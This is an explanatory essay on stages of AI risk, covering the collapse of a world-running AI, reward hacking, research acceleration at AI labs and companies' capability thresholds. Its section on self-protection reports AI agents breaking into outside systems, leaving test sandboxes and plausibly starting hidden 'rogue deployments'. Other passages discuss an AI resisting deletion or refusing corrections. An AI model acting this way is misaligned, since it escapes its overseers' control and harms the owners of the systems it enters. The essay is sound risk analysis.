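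People may have to prepare early for errors that arise late. A foolish command to a mature AI would be much less dangerous if the AI let people withdraw the command, and a dangerous new belief would matter less if the AI asked before acting on it. But an AI that rules the world doesn't need to accept corrections, so its developers would have to make it willing to accept them while they could still change it.

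## Collapse: when the AI that runs essential systems stops

Even a mature AI with the right goals could cause a catastrophe by breaking down. Suppose an AI has run the world's farms, power stations and hospitals for fifty years, and nobody remembers how to manage without it. If it stopped, people would lose their food, heating and medicine all at once. Turchin and Denkenberger call this *halting*. They add that the AI might control brain implants and be people's only protection against other AIs. Some of its machines might keep running after it stopped, and military drones with nobody in charge of them could start a war.

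The argument has two premises, that people can't survive without the systems the AI runs and that the AI stops running them. As with false alarms in nuclear command, an AI could become more reliable and still make a catastrophe more likely if people came to depend on it more. For example, if it stopped a tenth as often, but each stop was 500 times as likely to end civilization, the risk would be 50 times as high.

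A failure is catastrophic only if it also lasts longer than people's supplies. If people have two weeks' food and repairs take two days, they will go hungry only if something else goes wrong.

Turchin and Denkenberger think late-stage halting is improbable, which is one reason they expect the total risk to peak earlier. They don't estimate its probability, and a small yearly chance can add up if an AI rules for a long time. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one halt in a century is about 10%.

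### Technical causes

Hardware faults are probably the easiest to deal with. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an atom decaying inside a central computer and changing a single digit in the description of the AI's goal. But the AI could keep three copies of the description and go by the majority. If each copy had a one in a million chance of an error in a particular digit, the chance that at least two copies had that error would be about three in a trillion.

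Bugs are harder to rule out, because the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its size. A program with 300 on-off switches has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could test them all. Often this isn't necessary, since an engineer can prove that a calculator adds correctly without trying every sum. But parts that work separately can still fail in combination, and a larger system has more combinations.

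Self-improvement can introduce new bugs. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of creating a fatal bug, an AI that rewrites itself 500 times has about a 39% chance of creating at least one. A singleton has more time for testing than a young AI, but it may still have bugs from when it had less time to test.

Changing to a new version is also risky. An AI that replaces its whole program has to stop the old version and start the new one, and it may lose control of its surroundings in between. It could avoid this gap by keeping the old version running while it tests the new one, but if the new version failed the tests, it might resist deletion, a problem that a young AI also faces.

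Parts of an AI might also work against each other. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a rule that copied itself stopped Eurisko, an early program they call the first self-improving AI. A much larger AI might contain many programs with their own goals, which might compete for computing power as government departments compete for money. If the AI had spread across the galaxy, its orders could take tens of thousands of years to reach its most distant robots, which might revolt. But a revolt that far away wouldn't stop farms on Earth, at least for a very long time.

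An AI might also stop doing its job because it has found an easier way to score well. Developers often train an AI to get the highest possible score, called a *reward*. *Reward hacking* means getting the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Suppose an AI gets a point for every hour in which all homes have electricity. If it learns to change its own score, it can give itself a trillion points and ignore the power cuts. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such an AI to a drug addict. They think the danger grows with each round of self-improvement. They also say that Eurisko had a rule that tampered with its measure of success.

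Whether a capable AI would do this depends on its goal. If its goal were to supply people with electricity, it would recognize that a false score left them without it, so it would have no reason to change the score. If its goal were only a high score, it would change the score, but it might not halt. Turchin and Denkenberger say it might keep building memory to hold ever larger numbers, which could be dangerous for everyone else. It would also need electricity for its own computers, so it might keep the power stations running and cut off homes.

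### "Philosophical" causes

Turchin and Denkenberger also describe "philosophical" causes, in which the AI has no technical fault but its own reasoning leads it to stop. One such cause is that the AI finishes its task. In *A Map*, Turchin draws on the blog hitthelimit for the idea that a self-improving AI would eventually be able to solve any problem in a finite time, so it would achieve all its goals and stop.

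He objects that many goals, such as keeping people healthy, have no end. The AI might still stop if it arranged for the work to continue without it, but then stopping would do no harm as long as it had the right goals. The danger comes from a goal that leaves out maintenance. An AI whose only goal was to end malaria might take over the world's drug factories, end malaria, and then stop, even though nobody else knew how to run the factories.

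An AI might also decide that its goals are arbitrary. The philosopher David Hume argued that we can't work out how things ought to be just from facts about how they are. Turchin thinks pain, instinct and emotion keep people going anyway. An AI that could edit its own goals might have nothing similar to keep it going, and might conclude that the best way to carry out a meaningless task is to stop.

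But if no goal can be justified, neither can the goal of stopping. An AI could pursue a goal because its makers gave it that goal, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without any proof that warmth is good. The AI would also have a reason to keep its goal. If it wants to cure diseases, for example, it would expect to cure fewer of them after deleting that goal. This reply is weaker for an AI that is supposed to revise its goals by thinking about them, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Turchin and Denkenberger think such a design is especially likely to halt.

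Infinite values raise a different problem. Suppose the universe already contains infinitely many happy people. Saving a million lives doesn't change the total, because infinity plus a million is still infinity. An AI that compared only totals would rate all its actions as equally good. But stopping would be no better than continuing, so the AI would have no particular reason to stop. Its makers could also design it to compare the differences its actions make, and here the difference is a million lives. Turchin's example is a paperclip maximizer that halts after concluding that every possible paperclip already exists. He admits the argument is simplistic and says he includes it only to illustrate the kind of reasoning that might make an AI halt.

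Turchin also suggests that an AI might doubt its own existence. A calculation has the same result whether or not a computer carries it out, so the AI might be unable to tell from its own thoughts whether it is real or only possible. But if it doesn't exist, nothing depends on its decision, so it can plan as if it does.

These problems would generally stop an AI only if it treated an unanswered question as a reason to do nothing. An AI could set a puzzle aside after an hour and go back to running power stations. Turchin and Denkenberger add that there may be other problems too difficult for people to imagine. This is possible, but we can't estimate from it how likely such problems are to make an AI halt.

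Turchin thinks an AI might halt quite soon, as in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where hostile AIs go quiet about ten years after they begin. A novel isn't evidence that this would happen, but if an AI did stop after ten years of good service, people might already have got rid of whatever they would need to manage without it.

### What Turing's theorem says

Turchin and Denkenberger also rely on a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. They say that because an AI is a program, nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when it will halt, but this claim is much stronger than what Turing proved.

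Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody claims to have such a procedure, called Checker. We could use it to write another program, called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and runs Checker to predict whether that program would stop if it read its own text. If Checker predicts that the program would stop, Contrary runs forever. If Checker predicts that it would run forever, Contrary stops. When Contrary reads its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so Checker is wrong about at least one program.

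We can still predict what many programs will do. For example, a program that only counts to ten will stop. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the theorem doesn't rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for some programs. Programmers already have tools that can prove that certain programs always finish, though the tools sometimes fail to reach an answer. An AI's designers don't need a method that works for every program, because they could write the parts that control the power supply so that these tools can check them.

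The theorem also has little to do with reliability. It concerns perfect computers with unlimited memory and time, so a program that provably runs forever would still stop in a power cut on a real computer. Engineers can also deal with a halt they didn't predict, for example by using a simple timer to restart a computer that hasn't sent a signal for a minute. And even if nobody could predict whether an AI would halt, that wouldn't make halting likely.

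Turchin and Denkenberger mention another mathematical limit, from Löb's theorem. If a formal system of proof is consistent and can handle arithmetic, it can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that insisted on proof might therefore be unable to show that a new version of itself that reasoned the same way was trustworthy. This would be a reason to refuse the new version, but not to shut down the power stations. The AI could also accept strong evidence instead of proof, as people do when they board a plane.

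### Why an AI might lack a backup

A superintelligence could presumably think of making a backup. Turchin and Denkenberger hope it would recover from most bugs, for example by using a safe mode that runs only its most basic functions until somebody fixes the problem. They also suggest a less centralized design, like that of the Internet, so that one part could fail without stopping the rest. They warn that this design would make wars between AIs more likely, presumably because the parts could act separately.

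Backups help much less if they share a flaw. Suppose three copies of an AI are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If they also share a bug that stops all of them 0.1% of the time, they will be down together for nearly nine hours a year, and adding a fourth copy will hardly help.

To avoid shared bugs, the backup would have to be a different kind of system. But a singleton might not allow another AI that could run the world, because that AI could become a rival. People with hand-operated equipment would threaten it less, and they could at least keep some water running.

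Backups can also cause failures. On 11 January 2023, a computer system that sends messages to pilots failed, stopping departures across the United States and disrupting more than 11,000 flights. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the Federal Aviation Administration's preliminary finding that contractors had accidentally deleted files while working on synchronization between the main database and its backup.

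An AI's goals would also affect how well it prepared for its own failure. An AI that cared about people could store food, maintain old machines and teach people to use them. One that didn't might do none of this, but its goals would probably endanger people long before it halted. So halting would mostly cause a catastrophe if the AI had looked after people well but prepared badly for its own failure.

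This combination would be strange in a superintelligence, which supports Turchin and Denkenberger's view that late-stage halting is improbable. It would be less strange in an economy of many separate companies, where each might automate its work to save money and none would be responsible for what happened if everything stopped.

### Dependence without superintelligence

People could become dependent on computers even without superintelligence. In their discussion of narrow AI, Turchin and Denkenberger warn that power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers but are losing this ability. If the trend continues, they say, turning off the computers will leave people without food, heating and medicine. Nuclear plants and dams are also dangerous without constant maintenance.

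Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilization to an animal, whose cells can all die because of one tiny injury. The comparison is misleading in that people, unlike an animal's cells in general, can survive separately. Denkenberger has also co-written a paper about how to feed everyone if industry stops working, so he evidently thinks starvation could be avoided.

Two large failures in November 2026 provide some evidence about dependence. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and other office services began to fail. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, as reported in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). It affected users in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026).

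Microsoft blamed a combination of three problems: a bug that had been in its gateway servers, which handle incoming requests, since July; some servers being temporarily out of use; and extra traffic that Microsoft had redirected from its Teams chat service to the remaining servers. At one point more than 80% of the servers in the affected gateway were unavailable, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). CityNews describes the extra traffic as *failover*, which means switching work to a backup when something fails, so a measure to keep one service running helped bring down the others.

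On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States for about five hours. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said two types of router were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages. The supplier of the new device said the device had worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA hadn't independently confirmed L3Harris's finding when the company announced it, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

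WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that technicians had installed the same type of device in the network at least 68 times before without trouble. This is a good example of parts that work separately but fail in combination. The failure reached 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude flights. At times it affected both the main and the backup lines, so the backups were evidently not independent enough to keep normal traffic going.

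Neither outage came close to a global catastrophe, partly because people had other ways to do the most urgent work. British police couldn't receive online crime reports, so they asked people to phone about urgent matters, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). About 3,500 planes were in the air when the network failure grounded American flights, and all landed safely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers still had some working radio and radar.

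The controllers couldn't handle normal traffic manually, so they had to stop most planes from taking off. This works for aviation because a plane on the ground is safe, but stopping the heating in winter or a city's food supply would itself be dangerous. A fallback that works for a day might also fail after a month, when generators run out of fuel and staff are exhausted.

The engineers who repaired these systems also still had electricity, food and most communications, which they might not have in a global collapse. If power stations, telephones and transport all failed together, the people who knew how to repair them might be unable to reach them or talk to one another. Neither outage is evidence that such a joint failure is likely.

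Neither Microsoft nor L3Harris blamed AI. But AI services can fail too, and they may depend on the same infrastructure as other computer systems. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* says Anthropic reported an increase in errors affecting its Claude models on 16 November. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) says the Microsoft outage affected OpenAI, among other organizations. So a hospital that planned to use an AI service when its ordinary computers failed might lose both at once.

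The dependence premise is much easier to test than the failure premise. Nobody can wait a century to see whether a superintelligence halts, but a hospital can practice working for a day without its computers. If the staff can't find a patient's prescriptions, they can start keeping paper copies before a real failure.

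## How to tell which stage a system has reached

To judge whether a model is still narrow AI or has become young AI, a company could ask how general it is, how it compares with people, whether it improves itself and whether it tries to protect itself. These questions are based on Turchin and Denkenberger's definitions of the stages, as they don't offer a test. For the systems of late 2026, the answers point to different stages.

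### Generality and ability

The leading models clearly pass the test of generality, because the same model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about virology.

Whether these models outperform most humans depends on the task. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Very few people could find that many. The same article reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which is impressive for a robot but means about 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts.

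Research ability matters most here, because an AI needs it to improve itself. In an Anthropic demonstration described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine copies of Claude worked on a problem in AI safety. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. In a combined 800 hours, and for about $18,000, they closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. But this problem came with a numerical score, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. Researchers often have to decide which problem is worth solving, and they have no score for judging that choice.

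Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". He has a commercial interest in people believing this, although the essay argues for slowing AI down. The claim is plausible for many tasks on a computer, but it doesn't imply that any model is better than most humans at everything a young AI would have to do.

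### How much of the research AI does

Turchin and Denkenberger mostly imagine a single AI improving itself. Like Drexler, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead describe a whole research operation improving itself, with the improvements from one cycle helping to produce those of the next. So we have to look for self-improvement in a company's research as well as in its models.

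Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 groups at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's involvement from AL0 (none) to AL5 (AI does the work with no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

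By August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on about 26% of the research, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Claude graded its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness of the index. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not its effect on progress. If all tasks took equally long, and Claude did its 26% instantly while people needed as long as before for the rest, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It would go faster if Claude also helped with the other 74%, but the index doesn't measure how much faster.

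OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

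Both companies' results show that AI takes part in AI research, but this isn't enough for recursive self-improvement. AI can make a laboratory more productive without each system making the next one better at research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that greater participation doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

### How much faster the research goes

A more direct measure is whether AI systems improve faster when AI helps build them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model.

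METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed can differ from the whole company's. A programmer who finishes a month's work in three days may still have to wait weeks for a model to train. METR (2026) had already criticized a similar staff survey in May for its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The amount of code written is also weak evidence of a company's speed. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

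Anthropic's own estimates of the pace rose during the autumn. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speedup in that card at 1.5 times or more. In a later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times.

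The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This exceeds the Haiku card's figure because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

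METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause of the speedup.

The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in harder kinds of work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

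Progress can also speed up for reasons that don't involve feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025.

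Even if AI has doubled the pace, the process may be unable to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models it as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop depends on *elasticities*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

Suppose a 1% better AI makes research 0.5% more productive, and 1% more productive research makes the next AI 0.8% better. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.4% improvement. The next round adds 0.16%, and the total, including the original 1%, approaches 1.67%. AI has helped a good deal, but the effect dies out. If the product were 1 or more, each round would add at least as much as the last, and the improvement would continue.

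Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated from existing data that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They published this in September, before METR's assessment, and better data might change the result. But the two findings are compatible, because AI can make research much faster while the product is still below 1.

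People also still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. On 30 November, Amodei said models can't yet build their successors without people, but might soon be able to.

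He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If an improvement cycle took 60 days, the wait would cut the number of cycles in a year from about six to about five. Each cycle would take longer but produce the same improvement, so a process that could sustain itself before still could. Anthropic's ability to impose a wait shows that the process still depends on people's decisions.

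### Whether systems try to protect themselves

In 2026, AI agents from more than one laboratory got into outside computer systems without permission. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, test versions of Claude reached the open internet during security tests, exploited weaknesses in company networks and took data, according to inSüdthüringen's *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

The Hugging Face attack is closer to reward hacking than to a fight for survival, although it looks like the step from jailed AI to hidden AI. The young AI that Turchin and Denkenberger describe escapes so that it can survive and become more powerful. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. An agent with this goal has no obvious reason to stay hidden once the test is over.

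Motives are hard to establish from behavior, though. An AI that wanted to survive might also want a good score, since developers tend to keep the models that do well. So METR's finding makes self-preservation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A more worrying finding comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing about it. This is a small version of hidden AI. But an agent that can start a rogue deployment may not be able to keep it going while people search for it, and its motive need not be a lasting goal of survival. It might start extra copies of itself just to finish its task sooner.

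Anthropic's monitoring software checks actions before agents carry them out, which gives some idea of how often agents attempt something dangerous. IT之家 reports that in August the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A blocked action may be a dangerous mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, rather than an attempt to escape.

These incidents weaken Turchin and Denkenberger's assumption that an AI would break out because it has plans that its owners would stop. The agents of 2026 broke out while doing a task, so an AI may break out even if it has no long-term plans.

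### An extra stage or more than one scale

The leading models show some of the traits of young AI, but not all. They are general and beat most people at many tasks. They contribute to self-improvement but can't do it alone, and nobody has shown that they are trying to ensure their own survival.

One response is to put another stage between narrow and young AI. Turchin and Denkenberger's *seed AI*, which improves itself, probably with its creators' help, would nearly fit there. They count it as part of young AI, but it could be a separate stage for general systems that help build their successors and don't fight their owners. Its dangers would differ from those of the stages on either side. Terrorists could misuse such a system, as they could a narrow one, but it could also break into a company's computers without anyone telling it to. With this stage added, people would also know to watch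 for whether the improvement begins to sustain itself and whether the systems begin to resist control.

The other response is that AI systems' abilities are too uneven to fit a single sequence of stages. Even general systems are much better at some tasks than at others, and an average score hides this. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and an AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps but only a 5% chance at the tenth, running a power station. Its average chance per step is about 90%, but its chance of completing all ten is less than 5%. The same AI could still help a terrorist who needs it for only one of the other nine steps.

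We think the second response is better for abilities, because an extra stage would still group an AI that finds software flaws with one that designs pathogens. The first is more useful for self-improvement and self-protection, which depend on a system's relationship to its makers as well as on its abilities. A single sequence of stages would work better again if AI's weak areas caught up with its strong ones, but it may be hard to tell when this happens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

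### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

The leading companies set thresholds for each kind of danger and add precautions when a model reaches one, rather than trying to place the model at an overall stage.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is *High* in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and *Critical* if it could open up new ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development. Google DeepMind's *critical capability levels* are points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. They cover dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. Other Google DeepMind levels cover a model's ability to get around human oversight,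 which is close to the test of self-protection. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy include ones for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research.

One model can be at different levels in different domains. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in biology and cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement. The cybersecurity rating was a precaution, because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Seven months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. From a label like "narrow" or "human-level", readers couldn't have learned that GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against hackers but not yet against runaway self-improvement.

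The companies' thresholds for self-improvement differ a lot:

| Company | Threshold | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | As useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, with the model's help |
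| Google DeepMind | Automation | A model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
| Anthropic | Automated research | A model that can replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or two years' progress in one year, partly because of AI |

If AI tripled the speed of research, it could meet Anthropic's threshold but not the speed required for OpenAI's Critical level. So if one company announces that it has reached automated research and another announces that it hasn't, they may still agree about the facts.

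Anthropic's threshold also shows how hard it can be to tell when a company has crossed one. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day, in a stock market filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model, while the filing relies on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

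A good reason to rely on expectations is that test scores show how fast research was going when a company built its current models, so by the time they show a doubling, the faster research has already happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

An earlier dispute concerned existing data. In August, Anthropic estimated that research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. The difference from two is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the METR and Anthropic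 researchers involved leaned toward thinking they hadn't. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Crossing a threshold is therefore a reason to take more precautions, but it doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close.

Companies write their own separate thresholds for each ability, and can change any that become inconvenient. A model might also stay below every threshold but still be dangerous because it combines moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and biology. Ability thresholds also don't cover whether a system is cooperating with its owners or hiding from them, while Turchin and Denkenberger's rows for young AI do.

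### Levels of AGI

Another approach keeps a general scale but rates breadth and skill separately. In *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 paper that also proposed levels of autonomy, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first ask whether a system is narrow or general. They then compare its performance with that of people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
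| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The best chess programs are Superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Emerging. On a single scale, we would have to decide which was more advanced, although the chess programs are far ahead in performance and ChatGPT is far ahead in generality.

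To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. It can still have serious weaknesses in the rest, so two systems could both be Competent while only one of them could help make a weapon. Morris and colleagues warn that an AI could be dangerous if it became very good at chemistry before it was good at ethical reasoning. Physical tasks don't count toward the level, so a system could be Superhuman and still unable to keep a power station running.

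*Levels of AGI* therefore handles the first two marks of young AI better than Turchin and Denkenberger do, but its ratings for performance and generality don't cover the other two. A chess program rated Superhuman poses no threat, while an agent with a much lower rating may break into another company's computers to find out how its test works.

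## What the order of stages says about when risks arrive

A swarm of killer drones requires less advanced AI than self-improvement does, and self-improvement requires less advanced AI than running the world. Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme supports this order, but it doesn't show when any stage will come or how long people have left to prepare. Dating a stage requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the time left to prepare also depends on how long each defense takes to build.

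The same order of stages is compatible with very different dates. Narrow AI could become dangerous in 2027, an AI could start to improve itself in 2045, and it could take over in 2060. Or all three could happen between 2045 and 2046. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, allow for such differences by treating capability, the speed of takeoff and the timeline as separate dimensions. Their 14 dimensions give about 15 million combinations before they remove the inconsistent ones.

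The order of stages also reflects when a catastrophe becomes possible, which may be long before it is most likely. Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus that attacks machines would do more damage the later it came, because there would be more dangerous machines to infect. So this narrow-AI risk could be greatest after more advanced AI exists.

People should not always start with the earliest risk. Suppose killer drones are five years away and a defense against them takes one year to build, while self-improving AI is twelve years away and making it safe takes eleven. People can wait four years before starting on the drones, but only one before starting on the AI.

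### Adding up the risks

The order does matter for calculating the total risk, because people can only face a late stage if they have survived the earlier ones. The *stage hazard*, *h*, is the probability of catastrophe in a stage, given that people reached that stage without one. The probability that a catastrophe happens in stage *k* is then:

Pₖ = hₖ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ₋₁)

Here is an example with invented hazards. The last column gives the result if people could remove the narrow-AI hazard completely.

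| Stage | Hazard | Chance of reaching the stage | Chance of catastrophe in the stage | Without the narrow-AI hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | 5% | 100% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Young AI | 20% | 95% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Mature AI | 10% | 76% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Late collapse | 2% | 68.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Total | | | 33.0% | 29.4% |

Removing a 5% hazard from an early stage lowers the total risk of catastrophe by only 3.6 percentage points, because some of the worlds that get past that stage as a result have a catastrophe at a later one.

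This calculation assumes that the hazards don't affect one another. If people got rid of the narrow-AI risks by rushing to build a superintelligence to control them, they might make the next stage more dangerous. In the example, they would be worse off overall if the rush raised the young-AI hazard from 20% to more than 24%.

The calculation also assumes that every world that avoids a catastrophe moves on to the next stage. If a ban or a technical obstacle stopped AI before self-improvement in half of the worlds that survived narrow AI, the total would fall from 33.0% to about 19.0%. But people in those worlds would keep living with narrow AI, so its 5% hazard would probably grow.

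### Risk from waiting and risk from changing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from *step risk*, which comes from moving between conditions. Nuclear war is a state risk, because it could start in any year that nuclear weapons exist. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

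Suppose AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of the narrow AI stage. Shortening that stage from 20 years to 10 would cut its total risk from about 9.5% to about 4.9%. But if the change to self-improving AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, reaching it sooner doesn't reduce that chance, and may increase it if people would have used the extra decade to make the change safer.

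Most narrow-AI dangers are state risks, because somebody could release a pathogen or misread a missile warning in any year. A takeover by a young AI is mostly a step risk. The mature stage has both kinds. A singleton's goal depends largely on how people built it, but the singleton could also break down at any time during its rule.

State risks can also rise over time. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and went up by 0.1 percentage points every year, the total risk would be about 5.4% over 10 years and 19.1% over 20. Most of that risk would come in the second decade, so shortening the stage would help much more than in the example with a constant risk.

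### Where the risk peaks

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the probability and seriousness of AI failures will peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power. They expect a decline after that because an AI seems unlikely to halt at a late stage. This reason is incomplete because a paperclip maximizer could also kill everybody after taking over.

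Which stage has the highest risk depends on whether we date a catastrophe by its cause or by the deaths. Suppose that 15 points of the 20% young-AI hazard in the example are the chance that an AI with a bad goal takes over and kills people only later. If we date this part of the risk by the deaths, it belongs to mature AI, so the figure for young AI falls from 19.0% to about 4.8% and the figure for mature AI rises from 7.6% to about 21.9%. The total stays the same, but the peak moves to the mature stage. For prevention, the last chance to stop the AI matters more than the date of the deaths, as with the smile maximizer, and this favors Turchin and Denkenberger's estimate.

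Risk per year and risk per stage can also peak at different times. A 5% risk spread over a 20-year stage is about 0.26% a year. A young-AI stage that lasted one year and had a 1% risk would be nearly four times as dangerous per year, but would add much less to the total risk.

The surveys don't settle when risks arrive, because they ask about AI in general, not about each stage of development. In a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave an average chance of 18.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

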